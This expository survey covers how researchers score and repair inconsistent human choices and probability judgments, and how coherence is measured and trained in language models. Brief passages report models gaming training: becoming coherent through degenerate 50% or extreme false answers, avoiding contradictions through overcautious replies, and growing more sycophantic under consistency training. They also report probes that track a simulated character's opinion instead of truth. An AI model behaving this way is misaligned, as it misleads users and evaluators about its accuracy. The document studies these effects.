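Jacobson and Petrie (2007), in *Inconsistent Choices in Lottery Experiments*, compared people who could contradict themselves with people who couldn't. They used a 2002 survey of adults in Rwanda, both members and non-members of credit unions. A group of 181 people made five choices between pairs of gambles, seeing one pair at a time. Each gamble had two equally likely prizes. The table shows the low-stakes version, with prizes in Rwandan francs. At the time, 500 francs was roughly a day's wage.

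| Pair | Riskier gamble | Safer gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 or 400 | 500 for certain |
| 2 | 900 or 300 | 700 or 400 |
| 3 | 1,100 or 200 | 900 or 300 |
| 4 | 1,300 or 100 | 1,100 or 200 |
| 5 | 1,500 or 0 | 1,300 or 100 |

The safer option in each pair is the riskier option from the pair before. A consistent person can choose the riskier option at first and later switch to the safer one, but should not switch back. If someone chooses a certain 500 francs over a gamble paying 700 or 400, and then chooses a gamble paying 900 or 300 over that same 700-or-400 gamble, they have rejected it first as too risky and then as too safe. An unusual set of preferences could produce this pattern, but Jacobson (2010), in *Essays in Experimental and Environmental Economics*, considers a mistake more likely.

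In this group, 54% switched back at least once. In a second set of gambles, which included possible losses, 55% did. Of the 181 people, 50 were consistent in both sets. Someone who chose at random would have an 81% chance of switching back at least once, because only 6 of the 32 possible sequences of five choices are consistent. With low stakes and no losses, the rate was 73%, not far from random. With higher stakes, the rate was 37%, but the average prizes also differed more between the two gambles.

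The rates of inconsistency were higher than in Holt and Laury's study, probably in part because people saw one pair at a time. Jacobson mentions another experiment with this format in which 30% of students were inconsistent. Language models likewise contradicted themselves more when evaluators asked related questions separately.

Another 442 people picked one of five gambles shown together, so they could not give inconsistent answers. They appeared more cautious than people who made the low-stakes choices one at a time, averaging 0.56 compared with 0.44 on a scale from 0 (always the riskiest option) to 1 (always the safest). With possible losses, the averages were 0.53 and 0.43, a difference that was not quite significant.

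It isn't clear how much of this gap comes from the restriction. The two groups saw different gambles, and the average prize rose by 100 francs per step in the list of five but by only 50 in the pairs. Many people in the restricted group also lived in different parts of the country.

### Different repairs, different attitudes to risk

Researchers who allow inconsistent choices have to decide how to score them. Jacobson and Petrie tried several methods on the same answers. The simplest counts the safe choices and ignores their order. Two others change as few choices as possible to make the sequence consistent, with one breaking ties in favour of caution and the other in favour of risk. The last assumes that people mean to switch when they first choose the safer gamble, and ignores any later switch back to the riskier one.

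The table shows these methods applied to two inconsistent sequences, where R is a risky choice and S a safe one. The last column gives the average for all 181 people in the gambles without losses.

| Method | R S R S S | R S R R R | Average caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the safe choices | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Fewest changes, ties towards risk | 0.4 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Fewest changes, ties towards caution | 0.8 | 0 | 0.46 |
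| Keep the first switch | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The average person seems to favour risk under one repair method and caution under another. The repaired sequences all look equally orderly, so a reader can't interpret the result without knowing the method. A form that asks for a single switching point leaves the choice of method to the participants. Some may choose the first row where the safer gamble looks attractive, and others may look for the best overall compromise, but the form would record only the row they chose.

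Mistakes can also produce consistent sequences. Jacobson estimated how often this happened using a model in which everyone has a consistent preferred sequence but chooses the wrong gamble with probability ε each time. The best-fitting ε for all the choices without losses was about 0.22. The chance of making five choices without a mistake is then 0.78⁵, or about 29%. Yet 46% of the sequences were consistent, so if the estimate is right, more than a third of these contained at least one mistake. The model assumes that everyone is equally error-prone, which is unlikely, but whatever the exact figure, counting contradictions underestimates errors, and preventing contradictions doesn't prevent the underlying errors.

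### Do inconsistent choosers behave differently?

If switching back were only noise, economists would lose little by preventing it. Jacobson tested this by comparing people's choices between gambles with their financial decisions. One was whether to join a savings group, whose members pay in regularly and take turns receiving the whole sum. Another was whether to borrow informally, often from friends and family, which can damage relationships if the borrower doesn't repay. A cautious person should be more likely to join a savings group and less likely to borrow informally.

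Caution alone predicted almost nothing in either group, except that in the restricted group it was weakly linked to less informal borrowing. For the unrestricted group, whose answers could be inconsistent, Jacobson could also estimate the probability that each person had made a mistake. This probability was 100% for anyone who switched back and lower for people with consistent sequences.

With this information, a pattern appeared in the gambles that included losses. The most cautious people were an estimated 55 percentage points more likely than the least cautious to belong to a savings group if they had made no mistakes, but 64 points less likely if they had certainly made one. Caution was also associated with much less informal borrowing among people who had made no mistakes, and slightly more among those who had made one.

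These results suggest that the contradictions contained useful information, but the evidence is fragile. The analysis included only 89 people, and large effects in samples this small are often exaggerated. Jacobson examined four financial decisions with each of the two sets of gambles, and two of these eight combinations gave clear results. The result for informal loans was also no longer significant when Jacobson replaced the estimated probability of a mistake with a simple record of who had switched back.

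The explanation is also uncertain. People who make mistakes with gambles may also make poor financial decisions, or their neighbours may know they are unreliable and keep them out of savings groups. Or members of savings groups may have chosen less carefully in the experiment because they had a safety net.

Other research also suggests that inconsistent choosers are not a random subset of participants. *Correlates of Multiple Switching in the Holt and Laury Procedure* (Grüner, 2017) found that economics students and people who described themselves as more risk-averse were less likely to make inconsistent choices. Dropping inconsistent participants may therefore change the sample's average attitude to risk.

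### How far the human evidence applies to models

One of the main arguments against offering people a "don't know" option is weaker for language models. Krosnick and colleagues found that people used the option more when they made little effort or had already answered many questions. A model doesn't get tired, and an evaluator can ask each question in a fresh session, so no question comes late in the survey. Models can still overuse neutral answers for other reasons, but an evaluator could detect this by including some questions with clear answers.

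Forced guesses may also distort results more with models than with people. If people without an opinion guess at random, their guesses pull the result towards an even split. But GPT-4o sometimes picked the first option, whichever option that was. If every question listed "support" first, these answers would all count as support. Elkjær and Wlezien randomized the order of "support" and "oppose" for each participant, and evaluators of models need to do the same.

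Evaluators can also run a better experiment than the one in Rwanda, because they can give the same model both formats in fresh sessions. People remember their earlier answers, so Jacobson and Petrie gave the two formats to different groups, who also differed in other ways. The evaluator could show the model the whole list in some sessions and ask for a single switching point. In others, the evaluator could show only one pair of gambles, repeating each pair perhaps twenty times.

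If the separate choices switch once, at the point the model named, the restriction hid nothing. If they switch back at different places in each round, the model's answers are unstable, and the evaluator can measure the variation directly instead of estimating it from five choices per person. If they switch back at the same place nearly every time, the model has a persistent contradiction that the single-switch format would hide. Even then, twenty identical replies from one model aren't the same as one answer shared by twenty people.

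The link between inconsistency and financial behaviour is harder to test in models, because they have no comparable behaviour, such as joining a savings group. But evaluators could look for a similar link in the tasks that models do perform. Zhou and Ackerman found that models' fitted preferences did not affect how well the models wrote. This result is an average across models and topics, some with very consistent choices and others with less consistent ones. Comparing the more and less consistent cases would show whether preferences predict behaviour better when the choices behind them are consistent, as they seemed to in Rwanda.

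## What do methods for repairing people's probabilities do with the incoherence?

Early methods for repairing people's probabilities replaced contradictory answers with the nearest coherent ones and made no further use of the contradictions. Later methods also measure how much repair each person's answers needed and give more weight to people whose answers needed less. This weighting can make a group's estimates more accurate, but only if researchers ask questions whose answers could contradict each other and keep the original answers.

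### From one judge to a panel

Osherson, Lane and colleagues (2001), in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, asked college students to estimate the chances of weather events, some simple and some made up of several parts. No student's estimates were coherent. The researchers then searched for the coherent probabilities nearest to each student's estimates. These new probabilities were close to the originals and reliably more accurate. The researchers argued that people often know something about the chances of events but can't express it in coherent numbers.

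In 2006, Osherson and Moshe Vardi applied this idea to groups and called it the coherent approximation principle. The blog post *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) links it to a principle of "minimal mutilation", which means changing people's answers as little as possible. If pᵢⱼ is the probability that judge i gives to event j, the method looks for new probabilities cᵢⱼ that:

minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ (cᵢⱼ − pᵢⱼ)², provided that all the cᵢⱼ together are coherent

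For each judge, the sum includes only the questions that judge answered. Judges who assessed the same event get the same new probability for it, so the method resolves disagreements between people as well as contradictions within one person's answers. If every judge answers every question coherently, the result is the plain average.

When people skip questions, a plain average of their probabilities can be incoherent even if nobody contradicted themselves. The table adapts an example from *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues.

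| | A stock beats the market | The economy grows | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 75% | 20% | skipped |
| Bob | 60% | skipped | 40% |
| Chris | skipped | 0% | 0% |
| Plain average | 67.5% | 10% | 20% |
| Coherent approximation | 67.5% | 15% | 15% |

The average probability for both events together is higher than the average for one of them alone. The coherent approximation moves both figures to 15%. A form that rejected incoherent answers would have accepted all three people's replies, because the contradiction appears only in the averages. Predd, Osherson and colleagues developed the method for such cases in *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* (2008), so that experts could choose which events to assess.

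With many related events, the exact calculation is too slow to be practical. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues instead repaired small groups of events in turn, such as two events and their combination, and repeated this until the numbers settled. Their software processed 1,598 forecasts in about ten seconds, compared with several hours for Osherson and Vardi's program. The faster method's results can still break rules that connect events in different groups.

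The same paper gives a statistical reason for choosing the smallest squared change. If people start from coherent probabilities and their answers differ from these by random errors of similar size, the nearest coherent answers are also the most likely starting probabilities. Systematic errors, such as the pull towards 50% that Zhu and Griffiths proposed for language models, don't fit this assumption.

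### Why repair improves the total score

Repairing a set of probabilities in this way never worsens their total Brier score. The table shows this for a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain, which the repair changes to 60% and 40%.

| Outcome | Original total | Repaired total | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 | 0.02 |
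| No rain | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 | 0.02 |

The improvement is the same in both cases. It equals the squared residual, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 because each answer moved by 0.1.

A graph with the probability of rain on the horizontal axis and the probability of no rain on the vertical axis shows why. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between them. The total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the actual outcome. The repair moves the original forecast to the nearest point on the line, along a path that meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the original forecast to either outcome equals the squared length of that path plus the squared distance from the repaired forecast to the same outcome.

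With more events, the line becomes a shape with flat sides, and the possible outcomes are its corners. The nearest coherent forecast may then lie on an edge of the shape, where the angle can be wider than a right angle and the improvement larger than the squared residual. In general, if oᵢ is 1 when event i happens and 0 when it doesn't:

Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)² − Σ(cᵢ − oᵢ)² ≥ Σ(pᵢ − cᵢ)²

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a broader result. A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they really think. Under every continuous proper rule, an incoherent forecast scores worse than some coherent forecast whatever happens, and no other forecast beats a coherent one in this way. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, restate the theorem to include the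 size of the improvement. It is at least as large as the incoherence when the distance measure matches the scoring rule.

It matters whether the repair method matches the scoring rule. For example, the nearest-point method turns chances of 80%, 50% and 5% for three rival candidates into 65%, 35% and 0%. If the third candidate wins, the total Brier score still improves, from 1.79 to 1.55. But the logarithmic score, another proper rule, gives an infinite penalty because the repaired forecast gave the winner no chance. The repair that matches the logarithmic score gives about 65%, 32% and 2% instead.

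Absolute error, the gap between a probability and the outcome, is not a proper score, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. In the rain example, the repair leaves the total absolute error unchanged, at 0.8 if it rains and 1.2 if it doesn't.

### What the theorem doesn't guarantee

Repair can make a single probability less accurate. If it rains, the squared error of the rain forecast rises from 0.09 to 0.16, while the error of the "no rain" forecast falls from 0.25 to 0.16. Someone who used only the rain forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella would have been better off with the original 70%.

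The theorem also assumes that the evaluator making the repair has the right list of outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 45% chance of winning and leaves 10% for a third. An evaluator who overlooks the third party will raise each figure to 50%. If the third party wins, the total score for those two forecasts worsens from 0.405 to 0.5.

A repaired forecast can still be inaccurate. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues tested repair on five panels of 17 to 47 people, including business students forecasting stocks, basketball fans forecasting two games, and Houston homeowners answering questions about property and pollution. Each person estimated the probabilities of 34 events, 24 of which combined two simpler ones. The table shows average Brier scores.

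| | Stocks | Economy | Basketball, game 1 | Basketball, game 2 | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.309 | 0.243 | 0.239 | 0.228 | 0.318 |
| Each person repaired separately | 0.273 | 0.220 | 0.205 | 0.207 | 0.257 |
| Plain average of the panel | 0.286 | 0.207 | 0.203 | 0.196 | 0.234 |
| Whole panel repaired together | 0.245 | 0.200 | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.220 |

Repairing each person's answers separately improved the scores by 9% to 19%. But these repaired forecasts about stocks and housing still scored worse than 0.25, the score someone would get by answering 50% to every question.

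The theorem guaranteed these improvements, so they don't show that repair recovers hidden knowledge. A better test is the difference between the average probabilities people gave to events that happened and to events that didn't. The theorem doesn't guarantee any change in this difference, but repairing each person's answers widened it in all five panels. For stocks, it rose from 6.4 to 10.9 percentage points.

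An experiment with intelligence analysts shows how easily repair can make answers look better. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 British analysts statistics about four fictional tribes and a description of a detained man, then asked for the probability that he belonged to each tribe. The correct answers followed from Bayes' theorem and the simplifying assumption that the clues were independent. The four probabilities should have totalled 100%, but their total averaged 154% in one group and 177% in the other.

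Repair cut the analysts' average error from 23 to 15 percentage points, a reduction of 35%. It cut the average error of randomly generated numbers by about the same proportion, from 33 to 21 points, or 36%, so the improvement isn't evidence that the analysts knew anything. Their repaired answers were still more accurate than the repaired random numbers, which shows that they did know something. When the researchers also combined the analysts' repaired answers, the total reduction in error reached 61%.

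### Giving more weight to coherent people

Since a contradiction always reveals an error, it can also help researchers decide whom to trust. They can compare people by the size of the residual:

r = √Σ(pᵢ − cᵢ)²

For example, if someone gives four rival hypotheses chances of 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the repair subtracts five percentage points from each, and r is 0.1, whereas r is zero for a coherent person.

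Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, used incoherence to help judge the credibility of about 16,000 people who together made nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting the estimates by credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than the same kind of repair without weights.

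In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) asked 58 psychology students extra questions to measure their incoherence. The students judged four related statements on each of 60 topics. On the first moon landing, for example, they gave the probability that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that it was one of the two. The researchers used these answers both to repair each person's estimates and to weight them, and the resulting group estimates were up to 30% more accurate than a plain average of the original answers.

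*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan, Budescu and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of asking for probabilities and of weighting the judgments by coherence. Repair improved accuracy in every case. More coherent people were also more accurate, but the benefit of weighting varied with the method.

The three papers used different formulas to turn r into a weight. The table applies them to three people with residuals of 0, 0.1 and 0.5, whose repaired answers to a question are 80%, 60% and 20%. β controls how severely a formula penalises incoherence. When β is zero, everyone counts equally, and when it is very high, only the most coherent people count.

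| Method | Weight | Three people's weights | Group estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 53% |
| Wang and colleagues | e^(−βr), here with β = 5 | 1, 0.61, 0.08 | 70% |
| Karvetski and colleagues | ((largest r − r) / largest r)^β, here with β = 1 | 1, 0.80, 0 | 71% |
| Fan, Budescu and colleagues | 1 / rank, from most to least coherent | 1, 0.50, 0.33 | 64% |

Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the students' answers in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* to find out how much weighting adds to repair. They repaired everyone's answers first and then compared weighted and plain averages, so any difference came from the weights alone. In simulated groups of up to 100 randomly drawn participants, weighting reduced the average absolute error by up to 21.4%. This figure can't be compared directly with the 30% in the original study, which used the Brier score and included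 the effect of repair.

The reduction reached 38.0% in a second dataset, in which 2,858 people estimated probabilities about two species of turtle from statistics in the question. Anyone who applied Bayes' theorem properly would be both coherent and correct, so the task partly explains the strong link between coherence and accuracy. Knowing that Armstrong was first on the moon doesn't require probability theory, so the smaller gain in the general-knowledge test is more informative about whether coherence is a sign of knowledge.

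### When coherence is a sign of knowledge

Someone who knows the answer to the moon question will give Armstrong 100%, Aldrin 0% and "one of the two" 100%, which is coherent even if they have never thought about the rules of probability. Someone who is guessing has to remember earlier answers and do some arithmetic to be equally coherent.

In one version of Karvetski and colleagues' experiment, students judged the four statements about a topic one after another. In the other, they judged a statement from every other topic before returning to the first. Collins and colleagues found that weighting helped more when the questions were far apart. With groups of two, the weighted average then beat the plain one in more than 82% of simulations, whichever formula they used. When the questions were together, the minimum was 59%.

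Students who see related statements together can make their numbers add up without knowing the facts, as language models can when asked for related probabilities together. Arranging questions so that people contradict themselves more helps identify the people who know the answer, though Collins and colleagues admit that doing so may seem perverse.

Weighting can still favour people who don't know the answer. A student who is certain that Aldrin was first will answer 0%, 100% and 100%, which is as coherent as the correct answers and gets the same full weight. Heavy weighting tends to favour people who are both coherent and certain, which makes the group's error larger when those people are wrong.

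A student can also be coherent without knowing anything by answering 50% to every question, but the choice of questions can expose this. Giving 50% to both "Armstrong was first" and "Armstrong was not first" passes the check on opposites. If the student also gives 50% to "Aldrin was first" and 50% to "one of the two was first", the answers are incoherent, because the last probability should be the sum of the Armstrong and Aldrin probabilities, or 100%. The residual is about 0.29, and Wang and colleagues' formula with β = 10 would reduce the student's weight to around 6%. Karvetski and colleagues found that weighting worked better when they left out the check on opposites, which had given such students credit for coherence.

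In the turtle experiments, four people answered 50% to every question and happened to be coherent. With the most severe weighting, groups of 100 did slightly worse than groups of 25 in one version of the task, because a larger group was more likely to include one of these four, whose answers then dominated the average.

### Is coherence a stable skill?

The evidence is mixed on whether coherence is a general sign of good judgment. If it were, researchers could measure it once and use it to choose forecasters for other questions. Studies by George Wright and colleagues between 1987 and 1994 found no consistent correlation between people's coherence and their accuracy. Collins and colleagues argue that these studies were too small, and that overestimates and underestimates could cancel out in the coherence scores but not in the accuracy scores. They cite later research in which "superforecasters",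 the top 2% in a large forecasting tournament, were more coherent than other participants.

They found only limited support in their own reanalysis. When they weighted students by their coherence on the other 59 topics instead of on the topic itself, most of the benefit disappeared. The improvement was small and irregular when related questions were far apart, and almost zero when they were together. In the turtle experiments, coherence on one kind of question was a more useful guide to accuracy on another kind, probably because both required Bayes' theorem. Fan, Budescu and colleagues also found that weights worked better on the questions used to calculate them than on unrelated ones.

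A person's coherence therefore seems to reflect their knowledge of a particular topic more than their general judgment. A researcher who wants to use it has to ask redundant questions about each topic, because a single test beforehand won't identify the people worth listening to.

### Why the original answers have to come first

If the students' form had accepted only answers that added up, everyone's residual would be zero. Wang and colleagues' formula would give every student a weight of 1, and everyone would tie for first in the ranking used by Fan, Budescu and colleagues. Karvetski and colleagues' formula would require dividing zero by zero. The weighted average would equal the plain average, and someone who knew about the moon landing would count no more than someone who had adjusted a guess until the form accepted it.

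The turtle experiments used a partial version of such a form. When participants set the probability of one species with a slider, the screen automatically gave the rest of the 100% to the other. Nobody could get the total wrong, so it couldn't help distinguish careful participants from careless ones. Researchers could still calculate useful weights because participants' answers could still violate Bayes' theorem.

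Averaging people's answers before repairing them loses the same information. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines two flu experts who estimate the chance that the next pandemic will occur in 2019. Amira gives the claim 50% and its negation 10%, while Benito gives them 20% and 60%. Repairing their answers separately changes Amira's to 70% and 30% and Benito's to 30% and 70%, which average to 50% each. Averaging first gives 35% and 35%, which repair also changes to 50% each. But only a researcher who repairs the answers separately can see that Amira's needed twice as much repair as Benito's and give her less weight.

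Contradictions can also disappear in an average. If one person gives a 70% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain, and another gives 50% and 30%, the averages are 60% and 40%. These add up to 100%, so they need no repair, although both people contradicted themselves.

The original answers can also help an organisation judge its own methods. In the experiment with intelligence analysts, half had just learned Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a widely used technique in which analysts rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation. Their four probabilities totalled 177% on average, compared with 154% for the untrained group, though this difference could have been due to chance. Errors in the overall level of the probabilities accounted for 73% of the trained group's total error and 50% of the untrained group's, a statistically significant difference. After repair, the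 two groups were almost equally accurate, so an agency that kept only the repaired figures would have had no reason to ask whether its training made analysts less coherent.

Hess and Levine suggest using residuals in a similar way to study what language models believe. They propose training several probes on a model's internal activity, each of which estimates how likely the model considers a set of related claims. If the estimates are close to a coherent set, they would say that the model has beliefs about those claims. If the estimates are far from any coherent set, the model may have no such beliefs, or the probes may have missed them. But their proposal also trains the probes to be coherent, so a small residual on the training claims could reflect the probes' training more than the model. Testing the probes on related claims not used in training would be a fairer check.

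## Does making a model more coherent make it more reliable?

Making a model more coherent doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Adjusting a model's forecasts can remove the targeted contradictions without improving the forecasts. Training against contradictions can make a model coherent more broadly, but in one experiment, some small models became coherent and stopped tracking the truth. Most stayed accurate only when the researcher also scored their probabilities against the truth.

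### Playing forecasts off against each other

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster as a layer on top of an ordinary forecaster, which was GPT-4o mini in their experiments. It answers a question in four steps:

1. It writes one or more logically related questions, such as the opposite of the original.
2. It puts each question to the ordinary forecaster separately.
3. It finds the coherent probabilities that would earn a bettor the largest sure profit against the forecaster's answers.
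4. It returns the new probability for the original question and discards the rest.

For an event and its opposite, the third step amounts to averaging odds. Each answer implies odds for the event, p / (1 − p), and the new odds are the square root of their product:

new odds = √(odds from the first answer × odds from the second answer)

Suppose the forecaster gives an event a 99% chance and its opposite 30%. The first answer implies odds of 99 to 1 for the event, and the second implies a 70% chance, or odds of 7 to 3. The new forecast is about 94%, compared with 84.5% under the nearest-point method.

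The new forecasts can still contradict each other, because the tool pairs each question with a different partner. If three wordings of one question get 50%, 60% and 70%, the tool might combine the first with the second and the second with the third. The first two wordings then still get different forecasts, about 55% and 65%. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the tool to its own output, up to four times.

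This made the forecasts more coherent on the rules it targeted, and repeating it helped further. The improvement was largest for opposites, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for the law of total probability. When the tool targeted both opposites and paraphrases, both improved. But it did not reliably reduce violations of rules it hadn't targeted or make the forecasts more accurate.

The theorem about Brier scores doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to the total score for a whole set of answers, and ArbitrageForecaster keeps just one answer from each set.

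*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) reports mixed results from a simpler repair, replacing a small model's contradictory answers with the nearest coherent ones. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for pairs of opposite statements, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% for the same statement in two forms. The model was close to guessing on these statements, so forcing two answers to agree could easily make a correct one wrong.

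### Are a model's internal probabilities better?

A model might contain better probabilities than the ones it states. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, looked for them in Gemma 2 9B. They used questions about dice, such as the chance that eight rolls of a ten-sided die add up to more than 15, because the correct answers are known.

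For each question, the researchers took the model's embedding, a long list of numbers from its final layer. They trained a small network to compress the embedding to ten numbers and then rebuild it. The network also had to produce the embedding of the opposite question after they reversed the sign of the first of the ten numbers. Reversing the sign of an event's log-odds gives the log-odds of the opposite event, so a probability of 70% becomes 30%. They therefore interpreted the first number as the event's log-odds. The training used neither the correct probabilities nor the ones Gemma stated.

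The table shows the results for 480 new questions. Incoherence is the average distance between 1 and the sum of the probabilities for an event and its opposite.

| Source of the probabilities | Incoherence | Correlation with true probabilities | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's stated answers | 0.137 | 0.729 | 0.093 |
| Stated answers, normalised | 0.002 | 0.709 | 0.101 |
| Recovered from embeddings | 0.038 | 0.733 | 0.101 |
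| Probe trained on the true probabilities | 0.854 | −0.133 | 0.465 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the stated ones but not significantly more or less accurate. Normalising the stated probabilities made them at least as coherent as the recovered ones, with much less work. The recovered and stated probabilities had a correlation of 0.90, so the recovery method seems to have produced a more coherent version of the same estimates.

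The probe in the last row was almost perfectly coherent and accurate on the questions used to train it, but it was neither coherent nor accurate on new ones. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues significantly improved both Gemma's coherence and its accuracy by showing it the two opposite events together and letting it reason before answering. Because they made both changes in the same prompt, it isn't clear which one helped.

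Hess and Levine propose merging the estimates of several probes, but the result depends on how an evaluator merges them. If one probe gives a claim 99% and another gives it 50%, averaging the probabilities gives 74.5%, while averaging the log odds, as ArbitrageForecaster does, gives about 91%. Hess and Levine show that averaging the probabilities, weighted by the number of trials, gives the best estimate when each figure is a success rate from independent trials. Probes that read the same network are unlikely to be independent.

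### A coherent signal can track the wrong thing

Hess and Levine's proposal extends contrast-consistent search, which Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Burns and colleagues wanted to find what a model "knows" without giving a probe any correct answers. They reasoned that truth satisfies consistency rules that few other features inside a model satisfy, so a probe trained to be consistent should find it.

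The method appends "Yes" and then "No" to a question, and the probe gives each version a probability of being true, p₁ and p₂. Training minimises:

loss = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from answering 50% to everything.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, even one unrelated to truth. For example, a probe could output p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1 otherwise. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero.

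The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts about film reviews and trained probes on the internal activity of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but many identified the added word every time.

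In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included her opinion of each review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. A model trained to follow instructions showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion emphatically.

More logical rules would exclude some of these false signals. If "Banana" stood for true and "Shed" for false, choosing between the words at random would sometimes label "A and B" true but A false, which a logical rule could forbid. But Alice's opinions could obey every rule of logic and still be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have the same difficulty telling a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

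### Penalising contradictions in training

*Position* (Pres, Li et al., 2026) argues that developers should train models to be consistent. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it misses problems that appear only when answers are compared. For example, a model that agrees with every user may give each one a plausible reply, but its replies to users who disagree will contradict each other. Judging whether two answers are compatible can also be much easier than producing the right answer.

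One version of their proposal adds a term to the usual training objective:

total score = usual score + λ × average consistency

A group of answers scores 0 for consistency if they are compatible and −1 if they aren't, and λ sets how much this score counts. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid contradictions by giving overcautious, unhelpful answers, which is one reason to keep the usual score. They also accept that consistency could reduce performance on tasks where answers should depend on context. They cite experiments by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training amplified sycophancy, a problem it might be expected to solve. They argue that a model that explains itself consistently could be worth some loss of accuracy in high-stakes work, though they do not want models to be perfectly consistent.

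In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou trained a model with Reinforcement Learning from Exploitation, which penalises a model when a bettor could use a Dutch book to exploit its confidence levels across four types of related questions. This model was more coherent than one trained to improve its Brier score, on questions both similar to and different from its training questions. This is evidence that models can learn coherence that carries over to new questions. But the comparison doesn't show which model was more accurate, and the other model was trained to match correct answers and wasn't directly trained to be coherent.

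Dragonevskiy also measured accuracy, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. One version was trained only on facts. A second was also trained on facts, but with a penalty equal to the sure profit a bettor could make when the model contradicted itself. The penalty covered contradictions between a statement and its negation, and between answers to the same statement posed as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. A third version added a Brier penalty for probabilities far from the truth, applied to the same statements wherever the truth was known.

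The table averages results over four training runs for the version without the Brier penalty and over ten for each of the other trained versions. "Transitivity" covers sets such as "A is higher than B", "B is higher than C" and "A is higher than C", which the penalty did not include. The chain questions test the same kind of inference.

| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and Dutch-book penalty | Facts and both penalties |
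|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure profit: negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Sure profit: two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Sure profit: transitivity | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.0015 |
| New facts correct | 55% | 83% | 79% | 85% |
| Chain questions correct | 73% | 94% | 70% | 91% |

Training on facts alone made the model far more accurate but no more coherent, and clearly less coherent on transitivity. Adding only the Dutch-book penalty nearly eliminated contradictions about negation, but accuracy varied widely between runs. In one run, the model got 85.5% of the facts and 97.5% of the chain questions right, while in two others it did no better than chance on the chain questions. Dragonevskiy found that failed models had become coherent either by answering 50% to everything or by giving extreme answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

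With the Brier penalty added, eight of the ten runs avoided this failure. The Dutch-book penalty was also weaker in these runs, but that doesn't explain the difference, because four more runs at the original strength also did well. Part of the improvement may come from another change, saving the model at intervals and keeping the version that did best on a validation test.

Even in this successful version, greater coherence brought no clear gain in accuracy. The model got 84.8% of the facts right, compared with 83.2% after training on facts alone, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs. With a different model, Phi-3.5, the gap was larger (82.2% against 77.6%). But the more coherent Phi-3.5 was also trained with the Brier penalty, so the gain may have come from extra information about the truth.

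The same settings were less stable for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and one of the four runs fell to 51% accuracy on the facts. Four later runs with either a weaker Dutch-book penalty or a stronger Brier penalty all stayed accurate, but four runs are too few to show that the problem is solved.

### Training on outcomes instead

Developers can also reward accurate forecasts and see whether coherence follows. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer each question with a probability, and rewarded it for accuracy and calibration.

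The calibration score was 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, where q is the stated probability. An answer given with 70% confidence scores 0.91 if right and −0.49 if wrong. Chandak and colleagues combined this score with a reward for accuracy, because rewarding accuracy alone made the model's calibration worse, and using the calibration score alone discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions.

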